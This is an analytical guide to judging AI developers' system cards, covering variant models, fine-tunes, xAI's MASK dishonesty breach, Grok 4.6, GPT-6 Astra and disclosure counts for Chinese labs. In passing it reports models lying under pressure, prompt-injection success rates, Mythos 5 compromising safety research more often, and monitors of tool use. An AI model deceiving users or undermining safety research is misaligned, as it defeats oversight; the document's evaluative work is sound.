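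A variant can most safely inherit the standard model's card when the standard model stays far below every threshold even when given many attempts, or when it has already crossed the threshold and the variant has the same safeguards. The card does not carry over if the variant has had further training, and it is doubtful that it does if the developer's scaffolding does something customers could not copy. The commenter noted that OpenAI's API hides the model's full reasoning, so outsiders can only approximate how Pro chooses between answers.

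### What OpenAI published for later Pro models

OpenAI gave a clearer account of GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, seven weeks after the release of GPT-5.4 Pro. It wrote that Pro was the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with parallel computation. It said it generally treated GPT-5.5's results as strong proxies for Pro's, and had tested Pro separately where that setting could materially affect the risk.

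One of those tests shows why Pro needs a separate result. It asks multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to produce a biological weapon, and experts score 80 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored below that, while Pro scored 81.67 per cent. OpenAI gave Pro's score in a single sentence, without a margin of error, and left it out of the chart. The score did not change the safeguards, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as "High" capability in biology. If OpenAI had not been doing so, a card with only GPT-5.5's scores would have omitted a relevant result.

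The biochemistry results support the same conclusion. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26. The gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro was about five times the gain from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5. OpenAI had decided beforehand that a "jump in score of 30%" would call for further investigation. It evidently meant percentage points, and Pro scored only 8.29 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking. As a proportion of the older model's score, however, that gain is 27 per cent, close to the threshold.

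OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of GPT-5.5 are a better guide to what Pro could do, because some of them used a large amount of computation. OpenAI ran these tests on widely used software to rule out its highest risk level. It skipped one set of hacking exercises for Pro because GPT-5.5 had already come close to the maximum score.

The next generation had more settings to cover. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, introduced three models called Sol, Terra and Luna and promised curves showing how scores change with reasoning effort. Such curves improve on a single score because readers can see whether scores are still rising at the highest setting. At general availability on 9 July, OpenAI also offered GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and an "ultra" setting, which runs four agents in parallel by default. Ultra scored 74.3 per cent on a test that involves demonstrating flaws in complex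 software, compared with 71.2 per cent for Sol.

OpenAI updated the card for the July launch. An outsider judging that release should check whether the updated version gives separate safety results for "Pro" and "ultra". A curve showing how one agent performs as it thinks longer does not necessarily predict what four agents can do together.

### When a changed model needs a new card

A developer doesn't need to write a new card for every small change. California's law leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" largely to each company, so an outsider also needs to ask whether a change could plausibly overturn a conclusion in the existing card. If it could, the developer should repeat the relevant tests and publish the results in a new card or a dated supplement.

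Further training can affect almost any result, so developers should repeat the most tests after it. A developer that lets an existing model browse the web should retest the model on tasks that browsing makes easier and on its resistance to malicious instructions on web pages. If the model is given extra computation, the developer mainly needs to repeat the capability tests on which it scored near a threshold.

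Changes in tone can matter too. In January 2026 OpenAI changed the standing instructions of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational, according to the *Model Release Notes*. That change is unlikely to improve the model's ability in virology, but it might affect how attached users become to the model, which OpenAI measures in its tests of emotional reliance. A short supplement with those results would be enough.

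OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card a day after publication to describe the safeguards for API customers. For a later change to GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, it published a separate document, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, where it explained that it runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the model that way, and its capability tests at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but the safety tests don't show whether the model refuses as reliably when it reasons for longer.

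Models may also change gradually under the same name. OpenAI says that it is "continually iterating" on its models, and that its scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those in earlier cards. Readers can look for drift by comparing a model's score in its original card with its score in a later one. The comparison works only if the test is unchanged, and OpenAI sometimes revises its tests. In the GPT-5.6 card, for example, it merged its separate tests for hate and harassment.

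### Models built on open weights

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model (train it further) and upload the result under a new name. They usually write a new description for it. The original card stays with the original model, so its warnings can easily get lost.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, call this "documentation decay". They examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 498 had some kind of model card, but only 376 had safety-specific fields and 106 had an acceptable use policy. A model's popularity had almost no relation to how much its card contained about safety and governance.

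Even these figures may make the documentation look better than it is. The researchers searched the cards for words related to each kind of risk, and a bare warning that a model "may generate harmful content" would match without describing any test. The survey also covers popular models at one point in time and does not follow particular warnings from an original model to its descendants, so it shows that documentation is often thin but not how much is lost at each step.

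Copying the original card into the new model's page would not solve the problem, because the card's refusal results may be wrong for the new model. Anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse. The card's capability results may still be a useful guide after light fine-tuning.

A model's ancestry can also be hard to trace. Developers often train one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation when the aim is to pass on the second model's abilities. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, are subject to the MIT licence, a permissive open-source licence, and to the licence terms of their base models. If a card doesn't disclose these earlier models, the next developer can't tell where the model's refusals came from or whether it has picked up another system's faults. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage" problem.

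One proposed safety card would record the models and synthetic data used to build a new model, who shaped its safety training, and how it behaved under realistic attempts at misuse. Under the same proposal, hosting sites would pass this information along automatically and developers would sign their cards digitally, though a signed card could still be wrong.

For a fine-tuned model, an outsider should identify the exact base model, read its card, and look for a description of what the new developer changed. Refusal tests on the fine-tuned version are the most important thing to find. Without them, it is safer to assume that the original safeguards may no longer work. California's law and the EU's systemic-risk rules may not help, because they apply mainly to models above their computing thresholds, and many popular fine-tunes are far smaller.

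## Checking whether the evidence supports the conclusions

A card can come out on time and cover the right model, yet contain conclusions that its results don't support. The easiest way to check is to pick one claim, such as "the model gives little help with biological weapons", and follow it from the harm the developer fears to the decision to release. Judging claims one at a time works better than grading the whole card, because the evidence can be much better for one claim than for another. In OpenAI's o3 card, for example, the best-reported biology test at least partly met just over half of the applicable STREAM criteria, but Reed and colleagues found another that met only 8 of 22.

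A claim is *supported* if the published evidence would lead a careful reader to the same conclusion. It is *asserted* if the evidence is missing or barely relevant. It is *contradicted* if it conflicts with a result in the card or a rule in the developer's own framework. An asserted claim may well be true, but the reader has to trust the company.

### Following one claim through a card

| Step | What to look for | Common problem |
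|---|---|---|
| Harm | Who could do what damage, and how the model would help | A general word such as "misuse" |
| Test | A task close to the hard part of causing that harm | A quiz on related facts |
| Elicitation | At least the tools, attempts and effort that a determined user would have | One attempt with few tools |
| Result | A score and something to compare it with | "Better than the previous model" |
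| Threshold | A score, set in advance, that would change the decision | No number, or one changed after the test |
| Safeguard | Failure rates measured on the released product | A list of filters |
| Remaining risk | What could still go wrong with the safeguards on | No statement |
| Decision | Who decided, and which results counted most | "We believe the risk is low" |

Some claims need fewer steps. If a good test shows that the model can't do the harmful thing at all, the claim doesn't depend on safeguards.

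*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes a more formal method. A reader scores a claim from 0 to 4 in each of eight categories, and the weighted scores add up to a maximum of 100. Safeguards and remaining risk have the largest weight, 18 points, because many public safety claims fail there. Samadi also asks for a separate rating of confidence in the evidence, since a well-organised document may depend on tests that nobody outside the company can inspect.

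A total score can hide a zero in one category behind good marks in the others. A claim with zero for safeguards and full marks for everything else would score 82, even if it depended entirely on those safeguards. The total is therefore more useful for comparing documents than for judging one release.

### Where claims usually fail

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* is a June 2025 review by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch. He looked mainly at reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the models' results often looked strong, yet the companies concluded without explanation that the models were not dangerous.

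In reporting its biology tests of o3, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, a capability that would have crossed its "High" threshold. o3 came close to the limit of what one of the four reported tests could measure, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these scores put the model just below the threshold or what score would have put it above.

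OpenAI's claim about its models' hacking ability had the same problem. OpenAI said that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking exercises. Its Deep Research tool had solved 70 per cent of them, and OpenAI gave no figure for what would have been sufficient.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the thresholds at which the model would need stronger protection against biological misuse. It mentioned thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests mattered most. It also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which is weak reassurance because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities.

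A developer can also change how it interprets a test after seeing a result. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that its version of LAB-Bench, a biology test, had become too easy to be used to rule out dangerous capabilities. In its later report on Claude 4, it reported that the models were below the test's threshold and did not mention its earlier judgment. Readers can catch this kind of change only by checking the previous card.

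Stein-Perlman's other main concern was weak elicitation, and here the effect on scores can be enormous:

- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5 to 100 per cent.
- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72.
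- Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, another test of AI research. METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6, although Anthropic noted that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable.

Stein-Perlman accepted that Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities. Meta's conclusion was right, but its tests could not have shown that.

He called his elicitation examples "cherry-picked" because the companies published too little for a systematic study. He also doubted that test results had much influence on release decisions. His review covers the reports from early 2025, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong now. The review includes no response from the companies.

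A test may have little connection with the harm it is meant to assess. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI judged that many questions in WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test on weapons-related knowledge, resemble a science quiz more than real work. A high score shows that the model knows relevant facts, but someone building a weapon also has to make experiments work.

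A card may also mention outside testing without reporting what the testers found. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had.

### Grok Code Fast 1: a result above the company's own limit

Grok Code Fast 1 is an xAI model for writing software. In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that a tendency to deceive might increase the risk of loss of control. It chose the MASK test to measure this tendency. Testers ask the model a question neutrally, then ask it again under pressure to lie, for instance by having the model speak for a company that would find the truth embarrassing. The model counts as dishonest if its answer under pressure contradicts the belief it stated when asked neutrally.

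xAI also set an unusually clear threshold. It would deploy a system only with a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, six days after the framework, and gives a rate of 71.9 per cent. Chance can't explain a gap of 22 percentage points. Even on a test with only 100 questions, the margin of error would be about nine points.

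xAI released the model anyway and gave reasons for accepting the result. The first was that it had designed the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general-purpose assistant. But on the first page of the same card, xAI wrote that it had run most of the same tests as for Grok 4 because customers could use the model for general-purpose chat. Honesty also matters in a coding model, which might report that a program works when it doesn't. xAI ran MASK outside the coding software that customers would use, so the dishonesty rate in ordinary coding work could be higher or lower.

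xAI's second reason was that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. This is the better argument. A dishonest model can do less damage if it is bad at hacking, and Grok Code Fast 1 solved only 22.5 per cent of the exercises in a standard hacking test. However, the framework made no exception for weaker models or for coding models. xAI could have added one before the release and defended it in public.

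The company also suggested that the score resulted from training the model to answer every request that did not show clear criminal intent. That may be the cause, but it does not justify ignoring the limit.

The card gives the number that breaches the limit but does not mention the limit, so a reader would have to open the framework to discover the breach. AI Lab Watch did, and The Information reported its finding in the week that California's governor signed SB 53. Stein-Perlman told the publication that xAI was "trying to do so quietly".

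xAI's own rule contradicts the claim that the model posed a low risk of loss of control, but that doesn't show the model was dangerous. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If so, a score of 40 per cent would have been poor evidence of safety too. Stein-Perlman added that xAI had not replied to his criticism of the framework.

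The framework's second limit requires models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on a test that xAI developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. The card gives an answer rate of zero on a broader test of criminal requests but doesn't identify that test as the SecureBio one, so readers can't tell whether the model met the limit.

xAI also wrote that it observed "robustness to prompt injections", which are hidden instructions that try to take over a model. In its own results, 26.9 per cent of these attacks succeeded. For a model that reads files and runs commands on a customer's computer, that rate contradicts the description.

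### What happened to the 50 per cent limit

xAI (2025) kept both limits when it updated its framework in December 2025. SB 53's requirement to follow a published framework took effect the next month, so a similar result in early 2026 could have had legal consequences.

The limit was awkward to apply because the same model could pass or fail depending on the settings a customer used. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, which summarises xAI's figures for another model, gives a dishonesty rate of 47 per cent with reasoning and 63 per cent without it.

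The test changed as well. For Grok 4.20, xAI used a modified version of the MASK questions. For Grok 4.6, it used "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is a reasonable correction, since playing a role isn't lying. The reported dishonesty rate fell from 71.9 per cent to 1.9 per cent, but readers can't tell how much of the fall came from the new scoring and how much from a more honest model. SpaceXAI could settle this by publishing one model's scores on both versions of the test.

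By then xAI had dropped the limit. Its framework that took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026) contains no numerical thresholds and does not mention MASK. The company will release a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable" after considering risk tiers and safety margins for which it gives no figures.

The order of events doesn't prove that xAI dropped the limit to avoid another breach. xAI had kept the limit for ten months after the first breach, and much of the new framework's language comes from the EU's Code of Practice, so the company may have rewritten the framework mainly for European regulators. The first document to look for would be the justification that SB 53 requires for such a change.

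### Grok 4.6: results without thresholds

SpaceXAI states that the primary purpose of its Grok 4.6 card is to detail the model's capabilities and show where it is most useful. The layout matches that purpose, with 21 pages on capabilities (pages 7 to 27) and 11 on safety (pages 28 to 38).

Page counts exaggerate the difference, because many of the capability pages contain a single large chart. There are 21 numbered tests on capabilities and 18 on safety. But SpaceXAI compares Grok 4.6 with other companies' models on all 21 capability tests and on only three of the safety tests. On the other 15, it compares Grok 4.6 only with Grok 4.5, so readers can see whether the model changed but not whether its results are good.

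The most important safety claim concerns biological and chemical weapons. SpaceXAI writes that the model scores "below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge". FAIF is the company's framework, and dual-use knowledge is knowledge that could be used for both research and weapons. SpaceXAI concludes that the model would give limited practical help to someone who already has training.

The claim lacks support because neither the card nor the June framework gives a threshold. Unless xAI published another version of the framework in the six weeks before the release, there was no public number to compare the model against. The two numerical limits in the 2025 versions would not help, because one concerned refusals and the other honesty.

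The conclusion doesn't obviously follow from the results. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about fixing problems in laboratory work. xAI's card for Grok Code Fast 1 gives the human expert score as 22.1 per cent. The comparison is rough, because xAI gave that earlier model only the text questions. But a model that scores about three times as high as experts might well help a trained person, and SpaceXAI doesn't explain why it thinks otherwise.

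The card also doesn't make clear where all the safeguards behind the claim apply. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 recognised and refused every dangerous request in the company's internal biology and chemistry tests, and that "some deployment surfaces" have extra filters for weapons-related requests. The model is available through an API, two coding tools, Microsoft Office add-ins and several other companies' services, but the card doesn't specify which of these have the filters.

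SpaceXAI has better support for its claim that the cyber gains over Grok 4.5 are mostly in defence. The score for finding and fixing security problems in code rose by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points for attacking web applications and 0.7 points for exploiting known flaws. A multiple-choice test of cyber knowledge rose by 6.9 points, which fits the claim less well.

SpaceXAI also writes that third-party evaluators tested an unrestricted version of the model and "corroborated" its cyber results, but it doesn't name the evaluators or report their findings. It does name the outside companies that ran its coding, office and engineering tests, often on the same page as the score, and it thanks 14 partners at the end.

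The card's summary of refusals is accurate but narrow. SpaceXAI writes that Grok 4.6 "generally refuses more reliably than Grok 4.5" on the tests in one chapter, and the figures there agree. Elsewhere in the card, several measures got worse:

| Measure (lower is better) | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers on StrongReject, a jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Failures on self-harm requests | 0.50% | 0.84% |
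| Dishonesty on MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| False or unsupported claims | 0.98% | 1.7% |

All these rates are low, and the model improved a lot on a broader set of jailbreaks, from 0.73 to 0.04 per cent. But SpaceXAI does not comment on the declines, so anyone who read only the summaries would miss them.

SpaceXAI lists AI research among the model's capabilities. It asked an early version of the model to speed up its own software. In five hours, the model worked through 297 possible improvements and proposed seven changes, three of which the company now uses. Anthropic and OpenAI treat this kind of ability as a possible danger, but SpaceXAI presents it as progress. Because SpaceXAI sets no level at which it would add safeguards, there is no safety claim to check against the evidence.

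### GPT-6 Astra: what outsiders can confirm

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describes the model as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

According to Samadi, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework already distinguished "High" models, which need safeguards before deployment, from "Critical" ones, which also need them during development. OpenAI had some commercial reason to advertise a powerful model, but the label also brought it restrictions and scrutiny. Its claim that the model was powerful is therefore more credible than a claim that the model was safe would be with the same evidence.

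OpenAI also had to show that releasing such a model was acceptable, which is harder for outsiders to check. The release depended on the safeguards:

| Part of the case | What OpenAI reported | What an outsider can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model meets the Critical threshold | Little with an ordinary account, because OpenAI restricts the most advanced cyber abilities |
| Restricted access | Initial access for a group of testers, then wider access for defensive work | The published terms, and whether an ordinary account gets refusals |
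| Internal security | Stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints | Nothing without access to OpenAI's systems |
| Monitoring | Monitoring of the model's use of tools, which can stop activity that may be unauthorised | Whether it blocks some harmless test cases, but not how often it misses real attacks |

OpenAI described the access plan in its pre-launch update, *Path to Astra*, where it also promised to include test results in the system card and be open about the remaining risks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists the isolation, encryption and monitoring measures.

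The most useful confirmation would be a report from a named evaluator that had tested Astra both with and without its safeguards. The evaluator would need to test the final safeguards, which the UK AI Security Institute was unable to verify for GPT-5.5. Without such a report, it is easier to believe that Astra is dangerous than that OpenAI has contained the danger.

OpenAI handled a later change to its tests fairly well. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) recorded in the card's changelog that it had updated some alignment tests. It added a note to the main text and put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix.

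### Claims that depend on an earlier model

Some claims rely on the safety of a model the company has already released. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argued that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying behaviour. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

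Readers also need to check whether the company still holds its earlier judgement. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic referred to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved during cyber tests. Readers relying on the July comparison can find the company's current view of Fable 5 in its August Risk Report.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises an outside review of the card by a team at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. The team compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. Outside customers could not have tested them at that point either, because Anthropic had shut both down worldwide to comply with a US export-control order.

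The team found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because they depended on internal software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. It found similar problems at the other companies, but credited Anthropic with disclosing more than they did about rival models and about contamination, where a model has seen test answers during training.

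Simula's most serious criticism is that the card reported worsening results quietly beneath a reassuring headline. In tests by the UK institute, which Anthropic included in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. Protection against prompt injection and the handling of self-harm risks also declined. Simula's researchers saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

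A sevenfold rise could mean an increase from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent or from 10 to 70 per cent, so readers need the underlying rates to judge how worrying it is. The criticism of the presentation holds in either case, because a headline that risk is low should mention the main results that point the other way.

Simula also objected to a "covert safeguard" that makes the model worse at some advanced tasks without notifying the user. The word "covert" is only partly fair, because Anthropic disclosed in the card that it had limited the model's help with developing frontier language models and that the measure would not be visible to users.

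The hidden measure still makes Anthropic's claims about AI research harder to check. If an independent group tests the public model on building training software and gets a low score, the group can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguard reduced its performance. To find out, the group would need a version with the safeguard switched off, which only Anthropic can provide. Simula's summary includes no reply from Anthropic.

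### Five questions for reaching a verdict

These questions apply to a claim that a risk is low or acceptable. Stop at the first one that gives a verdict.

1. Does any published result conflict with the claim, or with a rule in the framework that was in force on release day? If so, the claim is **contradicted**, even if the developer has a sensible reason for making an exception.
2. Could any result have changed the developer's conclusion? If the developer gave no threshold and no other way to be wrong, the claim is **asserted**.
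3. Does the test measure something that a person would need in order to cause the harm, and did the testers try as hard as that person would? If not, the claim is **asserted**.
4. Did the developer set the threshold before it saw the result, and is the score clearly on the safe side? If not, the claim is **asserted**, unless it depends on safeguards instead.
5. If the claim depends on safeguards, an outside evaluator or an earlier model, has the developer published the evidence for that as well? If not, the claim is **asserted**. Otherwise it is **supported**.

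A supported claim may still depend entirely on the developer's own figures, so it helps to note next to the verdict who else has checked them.

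## Comparing the release with what other developers publish

Other developers' cards show whether a missing or thin card is unusual. They don't change the developer's own obligations, since a company that breaks a promise is still responsible for that even if its rivals did the same. But if a company claims that nobody could finish a card by launch day, or that a certain test is impractical, that claim is hard to believe when a rival has done it. The fairest comparison is between flagship models released within a few months of each other.

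### Recent flagships side by side

The table covers four developers as of 30 November 2026. Some of the models listed have successors. Anthropic, for example, has since published a card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. A question mark means the answer still needs checking on the developer's site, not that the developer published nothing.

| Developer and model | Days from release to card | Length | Results on severe risks | Tests of misaligned behaviour | Outside testers named |
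|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | ? | 244 pages | Yes, including the cyber findings behind the restricted release | Yes, about 90 pages | Yes, including Eleos AI Research on model welfare |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 0 to 7 | About 28,000 words | "Critical" in cybersecurity, a first for the company | Yes; OpenAI updated some on 22 September | ? (for GPT-5.5, SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute) |
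| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | ? | 9 pages, plus an earlier card and a separate risk report | Findings in five areas | ? | ? |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 0 to 5 | At least 38 pages | Yes, such as 67.4 per cent on a virology test | Yes, such as a dishonesty rate of 1.9 per cent | Not for its cyber tests |

The range for Astra comes from an outside collection, *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026). Its authors, who write for the newsletter Free Systems, condense developers' documents into "trading cards" that fit the main findings on one small page. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and the collection included a card for it by 10 September.

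Free Systems' *Model Cards* index lists 28 models, including Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, Mistral's Le Chaton Fat, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3, but none from Z.ai or Xiaomi. The index is a good starting point for a search, but whether a model is listed doesn't show whether its developer published safety results. For all six companies, an outsider should check the launch page, the download page and any technical report before alleging that a card is missing.

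The last column of the table also needs some caution, because reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found that more companies were using external evaluators but that these were not truly independent. When a developer names its tester, readers can at least ask who paid for the work.

Developers also emphasise different subjects. Mamirov and colleagues compared five developers' documents in late 2025 and found that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 card described the whole system in the most detail and included studies of reward hacking and the model's internal workings. Meta's Llama 4 documents covered energy use and compressed versions of the model, as well as severe risks. xAI's Grok 4.1 card concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use knowledge.

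Even when two cards include the same test, the scores may not be comparable. Campsie and colleagues point out that developers use different versions of a test, different tools and different amounts of reasoning. On older tests, the best models also score so close to the maximum that a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

### Why page counts mislead

According to one claim from July 2026, system cards ranged from 319 pages to no card at all, for Gemini 3.5. Neither end of that range is well supported. Google names its Pro and Flash models separately, so a claim about "Gemini 3.5" needs to specify which one. Free Systems' index includes Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash but no 3.5 model, though that could reflect the site's selection. The figures of 244 pages for Mythos Preview and eight for Grok 4.20 are more reliable, and they differ by a factor of about 30.

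Such a large difference in length matters because a full account of one test can take 300 words. A developer that runs 18 safety tests would therefore need more than 5,000 words to report them all properly. An eight-page card is too short for that unless it relies on other documents, as Google's nine-page card for Gemini 3.1 Pro does.

A system card's length is a poor guide to how well it covers a particular risk. A page may hold 500 words or a single chart, and the extra pages in a long card may not concern that risk. In the Mythos Preview card, the chapter on cyber capabilities takes up only about 3 per cent of the pages, although those capabilities were the main reason for the restricted release.

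Word counts remove the effect of layout but none of the other problems. Campsie and colleagues collected about 476,000 words in 22 model and system cards, and the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. At that average, at most 15 of the 22 can be system cards, and the rest must be model cards, which are usually shorter. An average system card takes about two hours to read at 250 words a minute. A longer card gives the developer more room to explain its tests, but it can also make a worsening result easier to miss.

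A more useful measure is the number of severe-risk areas for which a card gives a score, a threshold and a comparison with people or other models. The Grok 4.6 card is long but does badly on this measure because it has no thresholds and few comparisons with other companies' models.

### The SemiAnalysis count of Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, has counted published safety results across 857 models from nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The count runs from 2021 to 15 September 2026 and leaves out Xiaomi. The Indian Express carried Reuters' report of the findings:

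| Finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how the researchers recorded each model's release date and licence, then searched its model card, launch notes and technical report. They looked for a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, attempts to get around safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

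General assurances of safety testing didn't count. DeepSeek, for instance, says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models. That may well be accurate, but customers can't learn from the document how any particular model performed.

The first and third rows of the table add up to 844, which leaves 13 releases unaccounted for. Perhaps their developers disclosed something about safety that fell short of a result, but none of the press reports explains the gap. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026) adds that 16 models got their results after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. With the nine at launch, that makes 25 rather than 31, so the timing of another six is unexplained.

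Neither gap changes the overall conclusion. If all 13 unexplained releases had results, the share would rise from 3.6 to 5.1 per cent. If all six results of unknown timing had come out by launch, the share at launch would rise from 1.1 to 1.8 per cent.

Developers often release one model in several sizes. SemiAnalysis counted each size separately and did not apply the main model's results to the others. A company that released a model in eight sizes and published thorough tests of only the largest would score 12.5 per cent, while a company that released a single model with one limited test result would score 100 per cent.

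The rule makes sense because a smaller version may refuse harmful requests less reliably than the one the developer tested. But it makes companies with many versions look worse, and Arab48 reports that SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety.

Across all releases, 94.9 per cent have no published results, but that total includes 116 research models and goes back to 2021, three years before the Seoul commitments. Few people would expect a system card for a small research model from that year. A count limited to flagship models since mid-2024 would be far more useful for judging a new release. The closest available figure is for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Antipov calls them the most noticeable gap because 93 per cent have no published results, but that is slightly lower than the share for all releases.

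The contents of the documents are better evidence of a real difference than the percentages. According to Antipov, only four of the nine documents available at launch covered the model's behaviour, and only three included tests of cyber or biological capabilities. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of such capabilities. SemiAnalysis concluded that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. That conclusion does not depend on how it counted model sizes and versions.

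China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives no equivalent percentage for American firms, because SemiAnalysis didn't produce one. American developers probably publish results for a much larger share of their flagship models, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published cards for major models. But the same counting rules would lower their scores too. GPT-4.1 had no card at launch, and GPT-5.4 Pro would get no credit for GPT-5.4 Thinking's card. Until someone counts both countries' releases in the same way, we can't tell from the 3.6 per cent how far apart they are.

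Some Chinese models have also been through tests that the count doesn't include. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium-risk. But CAICT reports most of its results without naming the model, so a customer usually can't find the result for a particular one.

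A developer's rivals may also test its model. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic's red team wrote that GLM-5.3 did worse than Mythos Preview on a set of cyber tests. The team still considered GLM-5.3 to have crossed a meaningful threshold, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had not succeeded at any of the tests. Anthropic's test gives GLM-5.3's customers a result to compare with whatever Z.ai has published, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see a competitor.

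### How three scorecards are built

Scorecards seem to offer a quicker comparison, but they measure different things:

| | Foundation Model Transparency Index | AI Safety Index | AI Transparency Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) | Future of Life Institute | Mamirov and colleagues |
| Edition | December 2025 | Summer 2026 | December 2025 |
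| Subject | What a company discloses | How safely a company behaves, in six domains | How complete a model's public documentation is |
| Who decides the score | Researchers, item by item | Expert reviewers | Three language models, by majority vote |
| Result | Points | Grades | Percentage |

The Stanford index is the easiest to check because, for every question, Stanford CRFM gives the information it found, the source and an example of an answer that would earn the point. CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* shows how strict the scoring can be. One question asks for the five largest sources of training data from the company's own products. Alibaba got no point, although it discloses that it may use de-identified material from users of Qwen Chat, its chatbot.

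A low score on this index may therefore have little to do with safety tests. Developers are also scored on whether they name their web crawler, the program that collects pages for training. A developer could publish an excellent system card and still lose that point. Mamirov and colleagues also note that the May 2024 edition relied on information from the developers. Developers can supply facts that a web search would miss, but only if they cooperate.

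The Atlas uses only what a web search finds. For each entry in the framework, three language models read the search results and label the documentation as detailed, mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total, so anyone could afford to repeat it for a new release.

The Atlas gives 45 of its 100 points to safety tests and severe or social risks, but a developer can still score well despite a serious gap in what it publishes. The "Critical Risk" section is worth 20 points and covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, child safety and privacy. A company that published nothing on these but got full marks for everything else would score 80 per cent, about what the leading developers got.

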